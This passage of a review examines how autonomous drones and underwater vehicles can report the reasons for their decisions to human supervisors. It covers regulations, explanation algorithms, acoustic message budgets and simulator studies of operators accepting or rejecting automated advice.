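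In the man-overboard scenario, a drone's decision can look like a fault. A drone with a low battery normally flies back to its launch point. If it has found someone in the water and no other drone or rescue unit is near, the system switches off the automatic return. The drone stays, and when the battery runs out it lands on the water and floats there as a beacon. An operator who didn't know this rule might think the drone was malfunctioning and order it home, leaving the victim unmarked. The drone needs to report why it is staying, and the operator needs to be able to restore the automatic return if he has information the drone lacks, such as that a boat is about to arrive.

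Agrawal and colleagues describe several ways to respond to a drone's explanation besides overriding the drone. Someone who disagrees with its reasoning could watch it more closely, make it ask permission for a while, or have its image-recognition model retrained after the mission. People can also supply missing information, which is a much milder intervention than taking control. In the fire scenario, when firefighters notice smoke on one side of the building and add this to the drones' shared knowledge, the drones change their own plan.

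### Seven kinds of information

The table below combines the needs from all four sources. A dash means the source contains no clear support for the item, not that its participants rejected it.

| What the operator needs to know | Cook and Smallman | McDermott and colleagues | Van de Merwe and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Type and severity of a problem | Status and difficulties | What the system has perceived | Position, altitude and battery level |
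| Current task | – | Tasks and progress towards goals | What the system has decided | Current task and goals |
| Reason | Cause of an alert | Assumptions and inputs | The system's reasoning | Rationale, and what the drone knew when it decided |
| Next action | Whether a deviation will correct itself | Intentions and projected fuel use | Planned actions | Current plan |
| Confidence | – | Confidence level and how the system calculated it | – | – |
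| What would change the plan | – | How the system will adapt if the situation changes | – | New information or permissions from people |
| Help wanted | – | When the system needs help | – | Request to confirm that an object is a victim |

All four sources support telling operators the system's state, reason and next action. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers started from similar theories. Cook and Smallman and van de Merwe and colleagues all used Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model of information processing, and Agrawal and colleagues used Endsley's levels of situation awareness. People are also likely to mention reasons when interviewers ask about them. The MITRE column mixes planners' requests with topics in the guide that came from published research.

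The evidence is strongest for telling operators why the system did something, since in both the Reaper alert and the unexplained plays, operators of real systems had to search for the reason. The evidence for telling them how confident the system is comes mainly from planners imagining a tool they hadn't used.

### When people ask for the wrong thing

Cook and Smallman asked their experts what information they would need and in how much detail, rather than which displays they preferred. Their earlier research had found that people have poor intuitions about which displays help them, and they cite Andre and Wickens's article *When users want what's NOT best for them*. This is a sensible precaution, but operators could misjudge their information needs too.

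Two experiments on avoiding collisions at sea show how this can happen. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), participants preferred the layers of information that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decision-making. That tendency could lead to more missed interventions and wouldn't show up in a preference rating.

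The other experiment, *When Transparency Fails*, tested the kind of confidence figures that the Army planners had asked for. Participants in a simple simulation received recommendations from a highly reliable but imperfect decision aid. Some recommendations came with a confidence figure related to how difficult the situation was. Participants who followed the aid kept a safer distance from other ships, but the confidence figure didn't change how often people followed the aid or how safe their manoeuvres were. One figure in one simple task can't show whether confidence figures help in general, and a better display of confidence might have worked. Still, the planners' requests alone are a weak reason to add confidence figures to a display.

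### What the rules require

Regulators and standards bodies also expect people to understand the systems they supervise, but these expectations differ in whether and how anyone could check that understanding.

The main text for American weapons is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it wouldn't apply to an unarmed survey vehicle. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing of weapon systems but sets no score or error rate for "readily understandable", so test teams have to choose their own. In the table's terms, feedback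 on status covers state but not necessarily the reason. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an update to the directive as pending and argues that it should tighten the definitions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement guards against missed interventions, but the article has no matching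 warning about intervening when the system is working.

Neither article sets a numerical test of understanding. Words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately" leave room for judgement, which is probably unavoidable in a law that covers everything from recruitment software to machinery. The Act also has limited reach over autonomous vehicles. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it leaves the detailed requirements for AI in marine equipment, aircraft and road vehicles to those sectors' own legislation. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

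IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, comes closest to a checklist. It defines levels of transparency separately for different audiences, including users, the wider public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. An investigator may need a complete log that would be useless to an operator with two minutes to decide. For users, the levels above zero are roughly as follows:

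1. The user has accessible information about how the system works, with example scenarios.
2. The user has interactive training material and can rehearse with it.
3. The user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

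An assessor can check whether a vehicle has each of these features, so the levels are measurable, unlike "readily understandable". But they measure what the designer has provided, not what the operator has understood. A vehicle that answered every "why" with "following mission plan" could arguably reach level 3, yet its operator would be no better able to tell a GPS fix from a leak. A higher level isn't necessarily better for the operator either, since continuous explanation may distract someone supervising several vehicles.

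Shipping has the newest rules. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous surface ships, listed as resolution MSC.595(111) in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code came into force on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* reports that it will stay voluntary for at least two years. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that it won't apply to warships.

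The IMO's code for autonomous ships treats remote operators and crew on board alike. According to Shipping Telegraph's summary, *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), anyone responsible for managing such a ship should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, verify decisions that the system initiates, and intervene or override if required. Verification is demanding because the supervisor needs to see the system's evidence, such as the detected position of a vessel it is avoiding, and preferably have a separate source to compare it with. The summary gives no success rate or time limit for any of these tasks, which fits the code's general approach of setting goals and leaving open how to meet them.

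### Making "understandable" testable

McDermott and colleagues show how to turn a broad requirement into one that a tester can check. They start from the requirement that an operator must be able to redirect the automation's tasks. For an autonomous telescope, this becomes a requirement that the operator can change the scan pattern and can redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome.

Understanding is harder to check because testers can't observe it directly and have to judge it from performance. Fout and Ploski (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, propose measures for Marine units that include robots. They want to hold the machine to a set standard, as the Marine Corps already does with each Marine. Their thesis also covers the information that a small unit must share with higher headquarters, whose staff may have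 little information beyond the shared picture.

A test for unnecessary interventions could use recorded manoeuvres for which the examiners already know which ones need correction. Trained operators might each watch 100 recordings, 50 of which need correction. To pass, they might have to intervene in at least 45 of those 50 and in no more than 5 of the others, so an operator who always or never intervened would fail. The right figures would depend on how serious each kind of error is.

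## System demonstrations: turning an onboard decision into a report

An examiner can run such a test only on a vehicle that reports what it is doing. Getting from a decision in the vehicle's software to a line on the operator's screen takes five steps:

1. Detect that an action may surprise the operator.
2. Find the reason for the action.
3. Choose how much to say.
4. Send the report over the link.
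5. Show it on the shared picture with its age.

Researchers have built or designed parts of this sequence, but none of the systems below covers all of it. A demonstration can show that software produces a report and whether the report matches what the vehicle did. Most demonstrations involve no operators, so they can't show that operators understand the report or intervene more wisely because of it.

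### Detecting a likely surprise

An operator who received a message for every turn and change of speed would soon stop reading them, so the software has to choose what to report. *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020), a US patent application from the research institute SRI International, describes one way to do this, using a "self-reflection layer" that runs alongside an autonomous system's planning software.

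The layer keeps a running record of the tasks the system takes on or drops and the ready-made plans it considers for each one. The record includes whether the system classed each plan as unsuitable, acceptable, preferred or selected, and why. Classifiers then use the recorded context and reason for an action to estimate how likely it is to surprise the user. If the estimate is high enough, the system offers an explanation without waiting for a question. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) had argued in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that unprompted explanations are particularly useful in teams of people and machines, because correct behaviour that looks faulty erodes trust.

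Myers and Gervasio assume that anyone who shares the system's goals will have certain commonsense expectations, so the classifiers don't need a detailed model of each operator. They list seven kinds of action likely to violate those expectations. Most of their sample messages come from rescue and firefighting.

| Trigger | How the software could detect it | What the message tells the user |
|---|---|---|
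| Departure from past behaviour | Compare the action with logs of similar situations | "Aborting rescue mission because of engine fire." |
| Unusual situation | Check whether the conditions are rarer than a set probability | Why the drone is fighting a fire with civilians on board, which it normally wouldn't do |
| Information the user lacks | Check whether the decision depends on data only the system has | What the user may not know |
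| Broken preference | Work out what the user's preferences would have selected | "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds." |
| Equally good options | Compare the likely outcomes of different actions | That tackling two fires in the opposite order would work just as well |
| Change of plan | Look for a significant change of direction or target | "Diverting to rescue newly detected group." |
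| Indirect route | Compare the apparent destination with the real one | That the drone must collect equipment from a depot first |

The GPS fix shows why the choice of trigger matters. If the vehicle surfaces on most missions, its climb is neither a departure from past behaviour nor rare, so the first two checks would probably miss it. The last two would be more likely to catch it, because a spiral toward the surface doesn't look like a route to Area 2. Software that checked only for unusual behaviour would miss actions that are routine for the vehicle but new to the operator. Myers and Gervasio allow a classifier to give different answers for novices and experts, but both may be looking at a shared picture.

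These triggers detect surprising behavior, which can also result from a fault. If a faulty sensor reported an obstacle and a drone took a detour, the indirect-route trigger would fire, and the operator would receive a clear explanation for a mistaken detour. SRI's sample display gives the operator some chance of noticing such a mistake because it shows the context next to the action and the reason. In the example, a vehicle takes an unfamiliar road because that road is faster, and the context is an accident on the usual one. An operator with a traffic map could check the accident. The application reports no test, so it is unknown how often the classifiers would choose the right actions to explain.

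NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took a different approach, which Tech Briefs described in January 2012. The lab developed it because people who commanded remote vehicles without enough context misread the data and put errors into their commands, and they made more errors as the vehicles became more autonomous.

The laboratory's design has three subsystems. The first compares the vehicle's observed behaviour with a formal description of what the vehicle can do. The description is written in a cost-calculus, a notation that builds sequences from simpler behaviours. The subsystem looks for a bisimulation, which means that each of two processes can match every move the other makes, at every stage. If it finds no match, a learning subsystem builds a new expression for the behaviour. The third subsystem breaks the behaviour down into a decision tree and derives rules for explaining it.

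In the example, two boats approach each other head-on. Four behaviours compete to control one boat, and an arbitration module combines them into a single setting for the rudder and the throttle, so an observer sees only one turn.

A failed match could be the most useful output for an operator. A movement that matches nothing in the vehicle's repertoire is a reason to look closer, while a known manoeuvre that the operator may not have seen before calls for patience. SRI's triggers don't clearly separate these two cases. The brief also gives no test results, and a fault could produce a movement that happens to match a known behaviour.

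### Finding the reason from outside

The most direct method is to have the control software record the reason for each decision as it makes it, as in SRI's design. Developers then need access to that software and must update the explanations whenever they change it. Another method is to ask an expert on the system. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues did this for MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles, basing its explanations on an expert who explained their reasoning aloud.

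A surrogate model is a simpler model that learns to predict a system's behaviour from outside, so it needs less access to the system's internals. Its own workings are then used to explain the system's behaviour. Gavriilidis and colleagues proposed this approach for marine vehicles in 2022, with software ashore that would use whatever data the vehicles sent back. Their fuller account, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, reports how well it worked.

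They first interviewed an expert at SeeByte about how its software selects behaviours. From the vehicle's data streams they then extracted five features:

- whether a plan is ready
- the current objective
- the type of progress the vehicle is making
- whether the objective is the same as before
- whether the vehicle has found an obstacle

The model had to predict from these which of six behaviours was active: waiting, transit, survey, holding position, replanned transit or avoiding an obstacle. The 2022 proposal listed a GPS fix as a behaviour, but these six do not include it.

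Ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes, produced 5,056 records, or about one every 2.7 seconds. Consecutive records must therefore often have been nearly identical, and the data contain far fewer separate decisions than records. The researchers trained five kinds of model on these data. A decision tree got 89.8 per cent of behaviours right and a small neural network got 89.9 per cent. The weakest model, which classifies each record by its nearest neighbours, got 66.6 per cent.

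Gavriilidis and colleagues chose the decision tree. Each test on a feature leads to another test or to a prediction, so a person can read the path the tree took. Its near tie with the neural network also suggests that the missing 10 per cent was due to the data, not the choice of model. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect the same. They think the vehicle's software has an internal state that none of the five features captures, and no model can distinguish two situations with identical inputs.

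To find which features were responsible for a prediction, they also calculated Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when a given feature appears. For feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $n$ features,

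$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when it has only the features in $S$.

In an invented case with two features, the model gives a 0.10 probability that the vehicle is avoiding an obstacle when it has neither feature. With only "obstacle found" it gives 0.70, with only the type of progress 0.20, and with both 0.90. "Obstacle found" adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The type of progress adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and the report should name the obstacle because it contributes more.

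The software stores the result as labelled items for the vessel, its behaviour, the cause and the time. SimpleNLG, a rule-based generator, then assembles them into a grammatical sentence.

Gavriilidis and colleagues show four moments from one mission. In three of them, the model identified the behaviour correctly, for instance when a vessel changed course around an obstacle on its way to the survey area. The fourth explanation was false because the model predicted a different behaviour when the vessel had already started its survey. The researchers blame the value of the progress feature for this error. The Shapley values, however, attributed the prediction to the current objective alone, although the tree had also used progress and one other feature.

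In the real trial, two uncrewed surface vessels carried out a survey on the Charles River in Boston while obstacles appeared. The model classified 99 per cent of 1,331 records correctly. This was probably an easier test than the simulation, because the vessels never had to hold position, one of the behaviours the model had confused with others. The only errors were between transit and survey, and the researchers attribute them to the feature that should have marked the change between the two. Long stretches of steady transit can raise the accuracy without helping operators much, since they are most likely to want an explanation when the behaviour changes.

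The researchers evaluated the explanations only informally and left a formal study with users for later.

### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

The accuracy figures measure only how often the surrogate named the vehicle's behaviour correctly. A surrogate can name every behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the causes.

Suppose a vehicle climbs for a GPS fix when its estimated position error reaches 15 metres. In calm training missions, the error grows by 15 metres an hour, so the vehicle climbs once an hour. A surrogate whose features include the time since the last fix, but not the position error, will learn to predict a climb after 60 minutes. Its predictions will be correct while conditions stay calm, and the operator will read "climbing because 60 minutes have passed". Then a strong current makes the error grow faster, and the vehicle climbs after 35 minutes. The surrogate's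 reason no longer explains the climb, and an operator who has learned from its reports to expect hourly fixes has more cause to suspect a fault than one who never read them.

A developer can check for this in simulation by changing one input at a time. If the vehicle still climbs at 15 metres of error when only 35 minutes have passed, the elapsed time did not cause the climb. This test is especially important for the "what if" questions that Gavriilidis and colleagues want operators to be able to ask, because the answers are only the surrogate's predictions, which may differ from what the vehicle's software would do in a situation that never arose in training.

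Faults are a more serious difficulty. The surrogate must always assign one of six behaviours, none of which is "malfunctioning", and its features describe the plan and the obstacles, not the condition of a rudder or a sensor. It could therefore report that a vessel drifting off its route with a broken rudder is on a replanned transit. Operators would then see the same report for healthy and failing vessels, as with the inaccurate "GPS fix" message. Researchers would have to test the surrogate on failing vehicles and report those results separately to find out how often this happens.

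### Reading the reason from the system's goals

A system built around explicit goals can explain its actions more directly. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions based on their beliefs, goals and available plans. Such a program can store its options as a tree, with goals at the top and actions at the bottom. Each goal in between specifies whether the agent must do everything below it or choose one option.

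To answer "why did you do X?", Winikoff's algorithm starts at X in the tree and collects three kinds of factor:

- Goals: every goal above X that it serves. The algorithm leaves out goals that only offer a choice, since "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- Beliefs: the conditions that made X possible, and the conditions that ruled out other options. It skips any condition that an earlier step was bound to bring about.
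- Preferences: the options that were open to the agent but that it ranked below the one it chose.

His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card, better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own staff card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. When asked why it fetched its own card, the agent gives six factors.

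People usually have an alternative in mind when they ask why. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm's answer includes only the reasons that distinguish the two choices.

| Factor | Own card instead of a colleague's |
|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped, since either card serves this goal |
| It had its own card | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Dropped, since this is a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
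| Ann was not in her office | Dropped, since this rules out office coffee, not a colleague's card |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped, since this has nothing to do with which card to use |

The rule behind the table is short. Let $A(X)$ be the set of goals above the action and $A(F)$ the set above the alternative, which Winikoff calls the foil. The algorithm keeps only goals and conditions that belong to

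$$A_F(X) = A(X) \setminus A(F)$$

along with the conditions of X itself. It also looks at the lowest goal that X and F share, because that is where the agent chose between them, and keeps the preferences and ruled-out options that bear on the choice. Conditions for earlier actions disappear too, on the assumption that the person would have asked about an earlier action if it had been the first surprise.

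The same method could work for the GPS fix. Suppose the vehicle's software checks three options in order: drop the weight for an emergency ascent if there is a leak, climb for a fix if the position error has reached its limit, and otherwise continue the transit. If the operator asks why the vehicle is climbing for a fix instead of continuing, the answer is "position error has reached the limit". If he asks why it is climbing for a fix instead of making an emergency ascent, the answer also includes "no leak detected". An operator who suspects a fault needs the longer answer, so he has to be able to choose which alternative to ask about.

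If the operator doesn't name an alternative, the algorithm considers all the valid ones and includes any factor relevant to at least one. This is safer than guessing which one he has in mind, but the answer may be longer.

A badly chosen alternative can remove the part of the explanation that the operator needs. The longer version of the paper, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), includes a search-and-rescue drone that has agreed to guide a first responder but flies toward a charging station because its battery is low. The full explanation mentions the low battery. The short one omits it and explains only that the drone flew to the station "instead of charging the battery" because it was not yet at the station. This is true but useless to an operator who wants to know why the drone has left the responder.

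Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones on 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and no more than five branches below any goal. For every action and each valid alternative, he compared the number of factors in the two explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median number in the contrastive one stopped growing, so the reduction increased with the complexity of the decision. He also found substantial reductions in two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

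Since the algorithm works by removing factors, a reduction was certain, and the test could only measure its size. The conditions in a random tree have no meaning, so the test cannot show whether the remaining factors are the useful ones. Winikoff also surveyed people about such explanations, with mixed results.

Unlike a surrogate, the algorithm reads the same tree that the agent follows. If the developers have built it correctly, the reasons it gives are therefore the agent's real ones. Those reasons can still rest on a false belief, for example if a leak sensor is broken.

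Errors can also occur when someone puts the factors into words. In two of Winikoff's drone scenarios, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gives its task as guiding the first responder. Software generated these explanations and a person then wrote them out in English, so the error could have occurred at either stage.

### Fitting a report into an acoustic message

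An underwater vehicle usually has to send its report as sound. *The WHOI Micro-Modem* (Freitag, Grund and colleagues, 2014) describes a compact acoustic modem from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI). In a 2005 demonstration with several underwater vehicles, the modem had a range of 2 to 4 kilometres in very shallow water. A buoy with a radio can relay the messages to an operator farther away.

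At its slowest and simplest setting, the modem sends one 32-byte frame at 80 bits per second, according to WHOI's *Micro-Modem Software Interface Guide* (2013). The frame's $32 \times 8 = 256$ bits take $256/80 = 3.2$ seconds to send. The modem can also send at up to 5,388 bits per second, but receiving these faster signals requires an extra processor board. A report should still get through when only the slow setting works.

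The following layout for the GPS fix is invented, but it fits the modem's real frame.

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle number | 4 | 3 |
| Time of decision, to the second | 17 | 14:16:00 |
| Position, in metres east and north of a reference point | 32 | 2,140 and 865 |
| Depth, in tenths of a metre | 12 | 22.0 m |
| Battery | 7 | 64% |
| Action code | 4 | Climbing for GPS fix |
| Reason code | 6 | Position error at limit |
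| Measured error and limit, in tenths of a metre | 20 | 16.0 m and 15.0 m |
| Next action code | 4 | Resume transit |
| Expected time of next action, to the minute | 11 | 14:40 |
| Fault flags | 16 | None |
| **Total** | **133** | |

The report takes up just over half the frame and covers most of the information in the three levels of the SAT model. As plain text, "Climbing for GPS fix. Position error 16 m, limit 15 m. Back on route by 14:40." is 78 characters, which would need three frames at one byte per character, even without the vehicle's position or the time of the decision.

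Codes save this space because the software ashore uses a list to translate them into words. The vehicle and the shore must have the same version of the list. If an update changes the meaning of code 12 on only one side, the operator will read a clear sentence that gives the wrong reason.

Some messages are much smaller. Water Linked's *modem m64 protocol* specifies a payload of 8 bytes, or 64 bits. The vehicle number, time, depth, action, reason, measured error and limit take 63 bits, so they fit if the vehicle leaves out its position. The Micro-Modem also has a "mini-packet" with 13 bits for the user, which is enough for the action and reason codes and little else.

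In this layout the reason code takes 6 bits and the position takes 32, so a slow link does little to justify sending a position without a reason. There is a stronger case for not sending the whole history of a decision over such a link. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's design sensibly keeps the sensor data that led to a behaviour available, so an operator whose display supports it can ask for more detail. Over an acoustic link, though, the operator would have to wait for the request to reach the vehicle and for the answer to come back.

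The link also affects where to run the explanation software. A surrogate ashore can only use the data that reach it, so it is likely to fall behind when messages fail. Software on the vehicle can send the reason for a decision, which takes fewer bits than the detailed state data the surrogate would need. The surrogate is more attractive when a company runs vehicles from several makers and can't change their software.

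### Turning codes back into sentences

A rule-based generator such as SimpleNLG always turns the same code into the same sentence. The resulting reports are dull to read but easy to check, since an engineer can go through all 64 reason codes in an afternoon. Gavriilidis and colleagues next planned to try large language models, which could combine several messages and adapt the wording to the reader.

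Freer writing could help most in summaries of long recordings. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, develops methods for condensing large recordings from several sensors for people who review robot failures. One method selects key events and describes them in writing. Walker reports that user studies support the summaries' value for identifying and diagnosing problems. If a sentence looks wrong, a reviewer can check the recording, but the operator of an underwater vehicle may have nothing to check it against.

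A language model ashore may add something the vehicle never sent. Given the codes for "climbing for GPS fix" and "position error at limit", it might write that strong currents have pushed the vehicle off course. Nothing in the message supports this, but it is plausible, and the operator may pass it on to the survey manager. An error rate is more useful if it separates these inventions from omitted warnings, such as a leak warning.

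If a language model also makes the decisions, its stated reasoning is itself generated text and may not match what drives those decisions. Developers should test whether it does before using it as a report.

### Showing the report with its age

By the time a report appears on the screen, the vehicle has moved. At 3 kilometres, sound takes about 2 seconds to arrive, and the frame takes 3.2 seconds to transmit. Waiting for a turn to transmit can take much longer. If four vehicles share the channel and each gets a turn once a minute, a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 90 metres between reports, or 180 metres if one report is lost.

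Lost messages can also make an old report look new. The Micro-Modem can confirm that a message has arrived, but it doesn't resend a lost one automatically, so the vehicle's computer must either resend the old data or replace them with newer data. Suppose the 14:16 report fails twice and arrives on the third attempt, at 14:18. If the display shows the time of arrival, the operator will think the vehicle has only just started to climb. The display should calculate the report's age from the time of the decision, which is why the message includes that time, in 17 bits. For this to work, the vehicle's clock has to agree with the clock ashore. WHOI's *Synchronous Navigation With MicroModem* (2014) describes a related use of accurate timing, in which vehicles share a reference clock and report their position and the time in a single packet.

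Later messages may also update the position but not the reason, in which case the symbol will keep moving while the text beside it stays the same. Each needs its own timestamp, because a single "last updated" label for both would be misleading.

The display can use the expected time of the next action to distinguish expected silence from an overdue report. Until 14:40, the line beside the symbol could read "Climbing for GPS fix, decided 14:16, back on route by 14:40". If no message has arrived by 14:45, it could change to "No report since 14:16, return to route overdue by 5 minutes".

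All of this information also has to reach other people's screens. Freitag and colleagues show a plot from the modem's early years, with planned tracks as lines and position reports as coloured crosses. An operator could see from the crosses that one vehicle had gone back for a closer look at a target, and he knew why because he had sent it there. When the vehicle makes such a decision on its own, the software that feeds the headquarters' display has to forward the reason along with the position and status.

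## Simulator experiments on feedback displays

To test whether explanations improve operators' decisions, researchers have people do the same simulated task with different versions of a display. The simplest version shows only what the automation is doing or recommending. Another adds its reasoning, and the most detailed versions also add projected outcomes, uncertainty or both, roughly following the levels of the SAT model. Some researchers give each participant one version, while others give everyone all the versions in turn, which takes fewer people, though practice with one display can affect performance with the next.

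They usually measure:

- accuracy, or how often the participant makes the right decision
- decision time
- workload, often with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration
- situation awareness, often with questions on each of its three levels

### Accepting and rejecting advice

In many of these experiments, an automated adviser recommends a plan, and the participant accepts or rejects it. The researchers make some recommendations wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation is comparable to a missed intervention, and rejecting a right one is comparable to an unnecessary intervention.

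A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. If 12 of 18 recommendations are right, a participant who accepts all 18 without reading them scores 12. A participant who rejects all six wrong ones and half the right ones also scores 12, although the first participant needs to be more suspicious and the second less.

Someone who rejects good advice, like someone who aborts a healthy vehicle's mission, mistakes a sound decision for an unsound one. But participants are asked to respond to the advice, so they know there is a decision to make, while the operator of the spiralling underwater vehicle has to notice the spiral and choose to interrupt it. People may also reject advice more freely than they would abort a real mission, because rejecting a plan in a simulator takes only a click and perhaps leads to a slightly worse route, while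 aborting a mission can lose a day's survey. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a display helps people recognise unsound decisions than of how often they would intervene.

### More reasoning did not keep helping

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested 60 people with an average age of 21. Each supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and messages from a commander confirmed some dangers and reported that others had cleared. When the convoy approached a marked area, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Over three missions of about 30 minutes each, it made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command.

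One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as four hours ago. The table gives averages per person. Total rejections are calculated from the two error counts.

| RoboLeader's message | Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Total rejections | Trust score (12 to 84) |
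|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 3.60 | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 5.96 | 54.4 |
| With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 4.10 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason accepted about a third as many bad suggestions as people who saw only the recommendation. The reason probably showed them which of the commander's messages to check. If RoboLeader's stated reason was to avoid fog and the commander had just reported that the fog had cleared, the mistake was easy to see.

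Giving reasons did not reduce unnecessary rejections. The small differences were not statistically significant, and 33 of the 60 participants never rejected a good suggestion, so there was little room for improvement. Total rejections rose by about two-thirds, to almost exactly the six needed. If Wright and colleagues had counted only total rejections, the better display would have appeared to increase interference.

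The signal-detection measures show the same pattern. With a bad suggestion as the signal and a rejection as the response, $d'$ (the ability to tell bad suggestions from good ones) is about 1.4 without reasons, 2.2 with reasons, and 1.7 with reasons and age. The corresponding values of $c$ (reluctance to reject) are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages rather than each person's scores. They suggest that the reason made people better at recognising bad suggestions and less reluctant to reject them, and that adding the age undid much of that gain.

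Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would overwhelm people. The workload results give this explanation little support. Neither the questionnaire nor eye tracking showed a significant overall difference between the groups, and people who saw the age of the information reported less frustration than those who saw only the reason. The researchers' other explanation, ambiguity, is more convincing. A four-hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and the display did not indicate how much to discount it.

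The trust scores suggest that how much people trust a display may be a poor measure of how well it works. The group that was best at catching bad suggestions gave the lowest scores, although only its difference from the group that saw the age was statistically significant.

In a second experiment, participants could also see possible dangers on the suggested detour. Giving reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Reasons may therefore help most when the map gives the operator too little information, as it does with an underwater vehicle. Showing the age of the information again appeared to make people less careful, since they performed worse and decided faster.

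### Choosing plans for several vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants sent several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Every participant used three displays. One showed the basic plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also marked what the agent was uncertain about.

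*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a 2017 review by Bhaskara for Australia's defence science agency, reports these results. The table converts the reported rates into errors. The figures for the basic display are approximate because they come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Display | Good recommendations rejected | Bad recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
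| Basic plan | About 24% | About 45% |
| With reasoning | 13% | 33% |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | 11% | 19% |

Of these experiments, this one came closest to the result designers hope for, because people rejected fewer good plans and accepted fewer bad ones. Showing the system's reasoning cut unnecessary rejections by almost half. Adding markers of uncertainty made little further difference to those rejections, but it significantly improved people's ability to reject bad plans.

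The extra information helped in this experiment but hurt in the convoy experiment, although both kinds gave people a reason to doubt the advice. The uncertainty marks may have worked better because they were more specific. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows which part of the plan to question, while one who sees an age has to work out what might have changed.

Stowers and colleagues tested a related interface in 2016. According to Bhaskara, people accepted good recommendations most often when the display included reasoning, projected success and uncertainty, and least often when it included only reasoning. They also rated the fullest display the least usable. Bhaskara cautions that Stowers and colleagues did not report the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were significant. If the differences are real, this is another case of people disliking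 a display that helps them.

More information can also make planning worse. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers accompanied by a robot. Bhaskara reports that participants used less fuel when the display explained how much energy and time each route would take. When the display also projected the effect on the whole mission, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone, but not more battery power.

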